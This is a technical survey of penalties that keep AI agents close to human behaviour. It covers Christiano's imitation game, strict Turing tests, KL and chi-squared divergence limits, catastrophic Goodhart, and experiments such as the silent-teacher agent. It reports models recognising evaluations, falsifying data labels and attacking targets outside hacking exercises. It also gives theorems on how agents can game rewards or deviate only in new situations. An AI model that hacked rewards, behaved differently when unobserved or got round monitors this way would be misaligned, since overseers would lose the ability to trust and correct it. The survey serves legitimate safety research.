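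In the block-stacking example, Eva would first learn that quick stacks come from Hugh, and Hugh would respond by taking ten seconds. Arthur's slow stacks would then look like Hugh's, but a collapsed pile would give Arthur away, because Hugh always finishes the task. Arthur would now have an incentive to succeed, whereas before the incentive was to fail. An ordinary human-likeness penalty would keep the reference policy fixed, but here it has moved toward the machine.

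The rounds continue until someone gets stuck. Suppose Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always does it, and Eva, by assumption, can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur. Her classifier divides all the ways of doing the task into those it attributes to Hugh and those it attributes to Arthur. Arthur can't find a way that Eva attributes to Hugh, and Hugh can't find one that she attributes to Arthur. Training therefore fails only if there is no method that both can find and that would look the same to Eva whoever used it.

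Christiano calls what Hugh and Arthur can both do their "intersection", and it can be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection can't move at all. It also excludes any task Hugh can't do, however capable Arthur is. To get past this limit, Christiano would use bootstrapping, in which Hugh works with AI assistants from earlier rounds, but he says he is less certain how often that would work here.

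In exchange, neither AI system chooses actions for their effects on the world. Arthur and Eva compete at a guessing game, and only Hugh thinks about how to get the task done. Christiano argues that this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But Hugh needs to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, or he won't know what to change. Experience with generative adversarial networks also suggests that Arthur and Eva must stay roughly equal in skill.

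The full game also takes a lot of human labor, so Christiano would play it only occasionally once Arthur is in use. Most of the time, the system carries out Arthur's action. Sometimes it pauses first, and Hugh, without seeing Arthur's choice, takes the time to work out what he would do and how to make it look like Arthur's action. Eva then guesses which action is Arthur's, and Arthur gains or loses a point. Arthur can't tell in advance which decisions Hugh will review, so it should treat each one as if he will.

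### People with unusual power

A perfect copy of a person is only as safe as that person would be in the copy's position, which may be unlike any position a human has held. Developers could run many copies, run them much faster than a brain, or put them in charge of systems that nobody has controlled before. Cohen and Hutter's historical premise gives little reassurance here, because people have failed to take over the world partly because they lacked the means. Their claim that few people would accept extinction still applies, but it doesn't cover tyranny, which people have often imposed when they had the power.

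Copies of one person also lack a protection that a group of different people provides. Suppose one person in a thousand would abuse a certain position. If a thousand different people hold such positions, about one will abuse theirs, and the others can step in. If a thousand copies of one person hold them, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that nearly all of them will abuse their positions together. Speed makes it harder for others to intervene. A copy that runs a thousand times as fast as a brain does a year of thinking in under nine hours. A discriminator that took speed into account would identify such a copy at once, so a strict human-likeness penalty would rule it out, and much of its usefulness would be lost.

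Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* examines a plan to build a very capable system out of many weaker, human-like agents. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a person would be as trustworthy as the original, and names Christiano among the people he would trust with great power. He doubts that an imitation could be accurate enough to stay good "under some odd strains", such as serving as one small part of a vast organization.

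A system made up of good people may not itself behave well. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, though he knows no Chinese. If thousands of decent people each carried out one step of a computation that none of them understood, their decency could not influence the result.

In replies that appear alongside the text, Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful computation without knowing it. But he thinks harmful aims come from specific optimization pressures and don't appear just because a system grows. He plans to start with agents free of such pressures and combine them without introducing any. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can break hard intellectual work into small pieces that each worker understands, and Christiano proposes testing this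 with experiments on simple tasks.

### A strong enough Turing test

In an ordinary Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models already pass some versions, as a later section describes. The online post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* sets out a much stricter, hypothetical test. A machine passes as a copy of a particular person if no detector using up to 10^30 computing operations can tell the two apart by the information they output. The detector may compare many copies of each, over about a year of life and in every ordinary mood.

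In the post's thought experiment, such copies then replace the people who run the world, one at a time, starting at the top. If a replacement changed the probabilities of different outcomes for the world, the rest of the world would have served as a detector, and the copy would have failed the test. A world run by copies must therefore have the same probabilities of outcomes as one run by the people they replaced. The post offers this as one definition of aligned AI.

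This works only if the copies are nearly perfect. Small differences add up across copies as they do across decisions, so if each copy is at a total variation distance of 0.001 from its original, the argument no longer guarantees anything after a thousand replacements.

One commenter objected that human institutions fail in the ways people fear AI will: dictators resist correction, and organizations meet their targets in ways that defeat the targets' purpose. The post's author answered that matching the outcome we would get without AI is already worth a great deal. This answer is reasonable as long as the copies hold the same jobs, in the same numbers and at the same speed, as the people they replace.

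Another commenter disputed that passing a test could establish so much. Suppose a bank tests job applicants for trustworthiness, and one passes, is hired and steals the bank's money. It would make no sense to say the thief had failed the test, because a test is "something you do before it matters". If the bank had also advertised the job to brilliant con artists, the test would be almost irrelevant, and the bank would do better not to attract them.

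The author replied that the strict Turing test is a mathematical property, like a building's center of mass, not a procedure that anyone carries out. A system lacks the property if it ever departs from what the human would do, even when no one is watching. The claim still stands on this reading, but it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular system. The author's better answer is that if developers look for the smallest model that mimics a person, that model will have no room for an elaborate hidden agenda. Like Cohen and Hutter's replies, this answer relies on how the system was produced rather than how it performed in a test.

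A human-likeness penalty offers less protection here than pure imitation. Reward training selects for any system that scores well while looking human to the discriminator, and a skilled actor can do both. Passing as human may also require more ability than the system displays. Yudkowsky argues that building a Go program that imitates the Japanese master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than building one that beats him. On this view, a machine that passes a strict Turing test would probably be smarter than any human, and passing doesn't rule out side effects that human judges can't detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would avoid hidden side effects but doesn't find it plausible. He would instead have a more capable overseer inspect the system's reasoning.

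Longer tests help catch faults that appear whether or not anyone is watching. If a system misbehaves once in 1,000 decisions on average, a test of 3,000 decisions has a 95% chance of catching it. But making the test longer doesn't help if the system recognizes every test and misbehaves only outside them.

### Models that recognize tests

Leading language models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. In 2026, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments. According to OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's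 highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%.

Astra also behaved much better than a recent predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulated research task. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehavior were weak evidence about its alignment either way.

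OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the card's findings that future versions will always recognize evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. Comparing two models isn't enough to show that this will always happen, but Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognized tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counts of evaluation awareness based on that reasoning are probably too low.

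A model can recognize a test without deceiving the testers, and recognizing it can make the model look worse as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute points out that if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

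None of these models is a pure imitator, since their developers also used reinforcement learning. A faithful copy of a person would notice some tests too, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Still, in one of their replies, Cohen and Hutter argued that a subagent inside an imitator would have little reason to form beliefs about its own circumstances. The results count against extending that argument to models like these, because reward-trained models do form such beliefs.

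Testers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, so that the model being tested becomes the discriminator. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra write a new one, while another model simulated the software tools. A judge model that compared the simulated and real versions mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%.

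OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated turns and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. The drop was about 57% when OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, so awareness stated in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. Unstated awareness still could, and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect it. When researchers asked Astra to follow arbitrary rules in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

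## How a small KL divergence can still allow bad behavior

An agent can stay within a small KL divergence of its reference policy and still do things no human would do. One cause is that the reference policy is usually only a learned model of people, which gives some probability to actions people never take. Another is that the proxy reward can occasionally be wrong by an enormous amount, so even a tiny shift in probability toward those errors raises the average score.

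### A reference that only approximates people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines an agent that designers keep close to a predictive model of trusted people. The people need only be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. Even if the KL divergence between the agent and the model is small, and so is the one between the model and the people, the agent may still be far from the people. Ordinary distances rule this out because they satisfy the triangle inequality, but KL divergence doesn't.

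Suppose a trusted person always lays a coin tails up, a model of that person gives heads a probability of 1%, and the agent copies the model exactly. Then

- KL(person‖model) = ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats
- KL(agent‖model) = 0
- KL(agent‖person) = infinite, because the agent sometimes lays heads and the person never does

Training the model to predict human data makes the first of these numbers small. That number averages over what people do, so it barely increases when the model gives a little probability to something they never do. The penalty averages over what the agent does, and it stays small if the agent takes such an action no more often than the model predicts.

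### Novel situations

The problem is worse in situations that the human data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized Bayesian imitator that uses a method called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that could predict human actions. As in the previous section's rough calculation, each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and accurate predictions then raise its weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can do this exactly, but it represents very careful and open-minded prediction.

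Suppose something happens for the first time in the agent's history. By Theorem 1 of the paper, some policy then scores as close to the maximum as one likes, while its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most Δ bits (about 0.69Δ nats). Δ is the length of the code needed to specify the new event, the agent's scoring rule and a number that sets the target score, plus a small constant. This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how safe the imitated people were.

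For every program in the imitator's set, the proof builds a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and then predicts that the person will do whatever gets a near-maximal score. Each variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Their predictions match before the event, so data from that period does not change this ratio. The variants together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when the event occurs. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of high-scoring actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

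The agent incurs this KL divergence only once. Each high-scoring action it takes adds weight to the variants, so the imitator assigns higher probability to further high-scoring actions. The agent can also wait until something new happens before it deviates, since matching the imitator until then adds no divergence and uses up none of the limit.

The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal scores are bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can guarantee maximal reward only by taking control of the process that sets its reward. The people it imitates may never have done this, but the imitator still assigns some probability to their doing it in a new situation.

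The theorem's bound may also be loose in practice. If the extra code took 200 bytes, Δ would be 1,600 bits, or about 1,100 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a total limit of 20 nats is unsafe. The theorem matters more when designers set the limit per word or per action. At 0.005 nats per word, an agent that writes a million words is allowed 5,000 nats in total, and it can use most of them at once.

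More human data helps because fewer events are then new. Once the data includes an event, it provides evidence against the variants that switch behavior when that event occurs. The remaining variants need more complicated triggers, which take more code. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest future new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof counts reaching a given timestep as an event. Reaching step one trillion, for example, is always new, and a large round number takes few bits to describe. Some of these simple events may lie far beyond any real agent's lifetime, so in practice the problem depends on how often simple new events occur. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

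This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's defense of pure imitation in the previous section. An imitator that samples from its own predictions might follow one of these variants with a probability as low as 2^(−Δ), which is negligible if Δ is in the hundreds. The risk comes from adding an optimizer, which searches for high-scoring behavior among the possibilities that the imitator couldn't exclude.

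Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse, because a given shift in probability adds the same amount to that distance whichever actions it favors. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that the agent would then take an action more often than the reference policy does only if that action maximizes its expected score. This holds even when the reference is the human policy itself. A KL limit at least prevents the agent from doing anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

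### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

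A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built the limit into the network, giving each agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges fit more replies into the episode. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted continued silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which again used the budget only once, at the switch. The 10-nat agents moved in the same direction but couldn't always keep the student silent.

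Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent vs. base model | 11.3% vs. 88.7% | 4.0% vs. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent vs. base model | 15.3% vs. 84.7% | 29.0% vs. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent vs. 10-nat agent | 17.7% vs. 82.3% | 14.3% vs. 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length without raising the budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

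They also argue that the agents were further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly answering a polite student with silence. This is a guess about human data. Mixtral's training text may well include blank templates and broken transcripts, so its prediction of continued silence could be accurate for that text but still a poor guide to how teachers behave.

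The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the maximum reward, but its optimality isn't what makes it simple, so the result doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They did find that an agent can redirect a predictive model into a simple, unhelpful pattern with only a small initial KL divergence. They write that the result "is not catastrophic, but it is bad".

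### Rare, enormous errors in the reward

A small KL divergence can allow bad behavior even if the reference policy is a perfect model of human behavior. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. U is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

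Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability t^(−2), for t of 1 or more. The average reward is 2, and a reward above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. An agent that raises this probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10^(−12)) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0197 nats

Its average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. (The actual rise is about 2,000, because rewards above a million average two million.) The best discriminator could tell the agent from the reference only 50.05% of the time after one sample. By aiming for larger rewards less often, the agent gets the same gain for even less:

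| Rewards the agent aims for | How often it gets them | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| above 10^9 | 1 in a million | about 2,000 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
| above 10^12 | 1 in a billion | about 2,000 | 0.00000003 | 1,000,000 |

If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average by 1,000 by any method would require a KL divergence of at least 993 nats. With a heavy tail, the reweighted policy that is normally best under a KL penalty doesn't exist, because its rescaling factor Z is infinite for every λ. The agent can therefore always improve its score on its own objective, however heavily the designers weight the penalty.

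When the errors are heavy-tailed and true value isn't, an extreme reward almost always comes from an extreme error. The agent's behavior is otherwise unchanged, so its average true value can end up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The name is a little misleading, because the theorem shows only that proxy reward can rise greatly without any gain in true value. Whether the agent also does harm depends on which behavior the extreme errors reward.

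The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. In the example, the reference policy earns a reward of more than a million only once in a trillion samples, so an agent learning by trial and error would have to reach such a policy through a series of smaller errors. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise the reward and the KL divergence together.

More hopefully, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail when the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The highest scores then go to mediocre outcomes with large errors, so stronger selection brings true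 value back to its average of zero.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and treats optimization as selecting outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum, so the agent does worse than it would have without optimization.

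### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the other results looked light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making Llama produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

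That is good evidence against an easy exploit in these two models, but it doesn't rule out worse errors elsewhere, since the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that light tails don't guarantee good results when errors depend on true value, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a small language model to exploit a reward model by feeding it raw tokens without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This shows that a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores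 to text that an optimizer finds. It doesn't show that the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem holds, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, and these rewards came from the trained model.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But it scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail "heavy" when many answers score near the maximum, so its result is not evidence for or against rare, enormous errors in the rewards.

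### Changing the penalty or the reward

One possible repair is to limit the chi-squared divergence instead. It is about a million in every row of the table above (last column), so an agent can't lower the exploit's divergence by aiming for larger and rarer rewards. Zhang and colleagues study a family of penalties called Rényi divergences. KL divergence is the member of order 1, and the member of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). For orders above 1, they prove that a limit on the divergence also limits the average proxy reward if the reward's tail shrinks like e^(−t^θ) for some θ above zero. This covers some heavy tails, but not the t^(−2) tail in the example. When they made rewards artificially heavy-tailed, training with a KL penalty eventually lowered the scores from a stronger reward model, while scores under the higher-order penalties leveled off.

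Designers can also change the reward. Clipping extreme scores prevents catastrophic Goodhart because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create a new error when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes training the reward model to underrate answers whose scores are uncertain. Policies trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas policies trained on the ordinary proxy reward needed the penalty.

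### An imitator that asks for help

None of these changes helps when the reference model gives probability to things people would never do. For that problem, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had developed it as a standalone imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The policy keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

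Suppose three models of a driver remain plausible, and they assign probabilities of 0%, 1% and 10% to stopping on the ramp and the rest to merging. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model assigns it, so it never stops, merges 90% of the time and asks for help the other 10%. An equal average of the three models would give stopping a probability of 3.7%, which an optimizer could amplify.

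As long as the true human policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second. This removes the gap in the coin example. A parameter α controls how many models the imitator keeps. If the true policy starts with weight w, the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

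The imitator also asks for help less and less often. The cubes of its probability of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over all time. In a toy simulation, an imitator learned to recommend restaurants for a travel agent's fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is above 10^50, which is too large to be useful over any realistic period.

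The proposal has other drawbacks. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a realistic set of models. A small group of neural networks could stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires the set to contain the true human policy exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper is often unrealistic. Finally, someone has to answer the imitator's questions, and a car on a ramp can't always wait for a reply.

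The pessimistic imitator also limits what a very capable agent can do. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible, since the KL penalty still applies to good ideas that people rarely have.

Related work has made asking for help more practical in theory. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent facing irreparable mistakes must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior comes from a class that ordinary methods can learn, the agent can ask at a rate that falls toward zero while its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also seek high reward, in environments with infinitely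 many states and some permanent mistakes. The agent relies on applying what it learns in one state to similar states.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a similar, efficient algorithm. It uses several generative models, any of which may be unsafe, and either produces an output or abstains. It works without identifying which models are safe, but it relies on agreement among the safe ones, so it can't protect against a fault that all the models share.

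### Human continuations of the agent's work

Another proposal keeps the KL penalty but collects human data from the situations the agent creates. Researchers stop the agent partway through a task and have a person continue its work as effectively and safely as possible. They then train a model to imitate these continuations and use that model as the reference policy.

This would probably have changed the outcome for the silent teacher. Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence because the transcript was already silent, so the agent incurred the KL penalty only once. A person who took over after three empty replies would most likely say something to the student. With a reference trained on such continuations, the agent would incur the penalty again at every silent turn. The reference would still be a learned model, so the problem Theorem 1 describes in new situations remains,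 but fewer of the situations the agent reaches would be new to the reference.

The main drawback is the need for a continuing supply of skilled human work, since the situations change as the agent learns. The people must also understand the agent's work so far well enough to continue it, which becomes harder as the agent's abilities surpass theirs. Using a base model as the reference avoids the need for this human work, but a base model may be less capable than a person and may continue whatever odd pattern the agent has started.

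## Experiments that add a discriminator to the reward

Designers who have only recordings of people can still penalize an agent for departing from human behavior by training a discriminator. Researchers first used discriminators to train agents that only imitate, and later to keep agents that pursue another goal close to familiar behavior.

### Passing for the demonstrator

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, repeats three steps:

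1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes there.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. Its output D estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.
3. Give the policy a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each pair, and improve it by reinforcement learning.

In the driving example from the first section, the ideal D was 0.66 for merging and 0.02 for stopping. Merging earns 1.09 and stopping earns 0.02, so the policy learns to merge more often. As it does, the discriminator's estimates move toward one half. Once the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere. Every state-action pair then earns ln 2, or 0.69, so changing the policy would not increase its reward. Because the pairs come from complete runs, the policy matches the demonstrator's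 occupancy measure, not only the demonstrator's choices in each state.

With an ideal discriminator, the policy's average reward is

ln 2 − KL(π‖m)

where π and h now stand for the occupancy measures of the agent and the human, and m is an equal mixture of the two. This KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, because m gives every pair at least half the probability that π does. An agent that only does things no human would do therefore loses just 0.69 per decision compared with a perfect imitator. If designers use this reward as a brake on another goal, it has the same weakness as total variation distance. A large enough gain in proxy reward outweighs it, however unheard-of the action.

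Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, in which a body had to walk or run, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's score and usually beat the older methods they tried.

Peng and colleagues (2021) trained simulated characters with two rewards, in a method they called adversarial motion priors. A character earns one reward for its task, such as reaching a target, and another for moving in ways that a discriminator can't tell from recorded motion. This has the same structure as a human-likeness penalty, but they used it to make movement look natural, not for safety.

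### A proxy that works only near the reference

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the most direct test of such a penalty against reward hacking. They consider a proxy reward reasonable, and call it a correlated proxy, if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over state-action pairs sampled as often as the reference policy visits them. This definition doesn't restrict the proxy in situations the reference policy never reaches. They define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, so a mediocre policy that at least matches the reference doesn't count.

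Learned reward models can satisfy this definition too. If a model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

Their Theorem 5.1 turns the correlation into a guarantee. Let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference and T its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

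T ≥ (1/r) × ( G − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof resembles the covariance argument in the second section. Take the proxy reward minus r times the true reward, in the same units. Under the reference, this quantity has a variance of 1 − r². When the agent replaces the reference, its average changes by G − rT. That change is a covariance with the density ratio, so it can't exceed √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

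If χ² is 1 and r is 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to rise when the proxy rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.87, and no policy at this χ² can raise it by more than 1. A weak proxy therefore guarantees improvement only within a narrow range. In some environments no policy meets the condition, even though some policies are better than the reference. If the agent does anything that the reference never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Designers also need to estimate r, which depends on the true reward they could not write down.

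The theorem motivates maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ². In each round, Laidlaw and colleagues collect runs from the agent and the reference and train a discriminator to output d, the logarithm of the density ratio. The average of e^d − 1 over the agent's runs estimates χ². They then subtract (λ/√χ²) × e^d from the reward for each state-action pair and update the policy. This penalty grows in proportion to how much more often the agent does something than the reference does, whereas GAIL's reward only falls to zero. In practice, they had to clip the penalty to keep numerical errors from breaking training, so it is finite even for an action the reference never takes.

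### How much the penalty recovered

The tests used the traffic simulation and three other environments. In the first, an agent sets lockdown levels during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences of its decisions. In the second, an agent doses insulin for people with diabetes, and the proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The third is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

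The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the penalty weight that worked best. The last column shows the occupancy penalty's gain over the reference as a fraction of the gain from training on the true reward.

| Task | No penalty | Reference | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
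| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | over 100% |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference on every task. With the occupancy penalty, it did better than the reference on every task, although the gain on the pandemic task was small. Even the best variant on that task, a KL penalty on the states visited, recovered only 21%. The tomato robot did better when trained with the penalty than when trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward doesn't always find the best possible policy.

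Of these reference policies, only the pandemic one includes recorded human decisions. It imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones. The traffic reference imitates the formula for human driving, and the insulin reference imitates an automatic controller tuned by the simulator's designers. The tomato robot's reference was a policy trained on the true reward and then made to act at random a tenth of the time, which is a better guide than designers with a flawed reward would have.

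The penalty also recovered least in the pandemic task. The agent trained on the true reward did far better than the reference there, so policies that the governments never tried may account for much of its advantage. This would be an example of the loss of capability described in the second section, but a single task can't establish it.

The penalty weights are another reason for caution. Laidlaw and colleagues chose them by their results under the true reward, which designers wouldn't know, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Other weights can do much worse. In the pandemic task, half the best weight gave a true reward of −27.16, far below the reference. In the insulin task, five times the best weight gave −113.3, also well below the reference. By Theorem 5.1, an exact optimizer with that weight would have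 done at least as well as the reference, so the insulin result is probably due to error in the discriminator or in the policy's training.

The agents were also small neural networks, and their hacks were conspicuous. A car parked on a ramp or a patient with blood sugar far outside the healthy range looks unlike the reference even in a single state-action pair, which is all the discriminator examines at a time. These experiments therefore can't show how the penalty would work against an agent that causes harm through a series of individually normal steps, or against one capable enough to search for hacks the discriminator misses.

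Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a small language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. More importantly, the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's, the five models trained with the chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The five trained with the KL penalty won between 12% and 54%, because one of them had hacked its reward.

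### Why matching states beats matching actions

The insulin task shows the clearest difference between the two kinds of penalty. The agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Each dose looks ordinary for a patient with that glucose level, so a penalty on actions stays small. But the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy rises as this happens, because the reference rarely lets a patient reach those levels.

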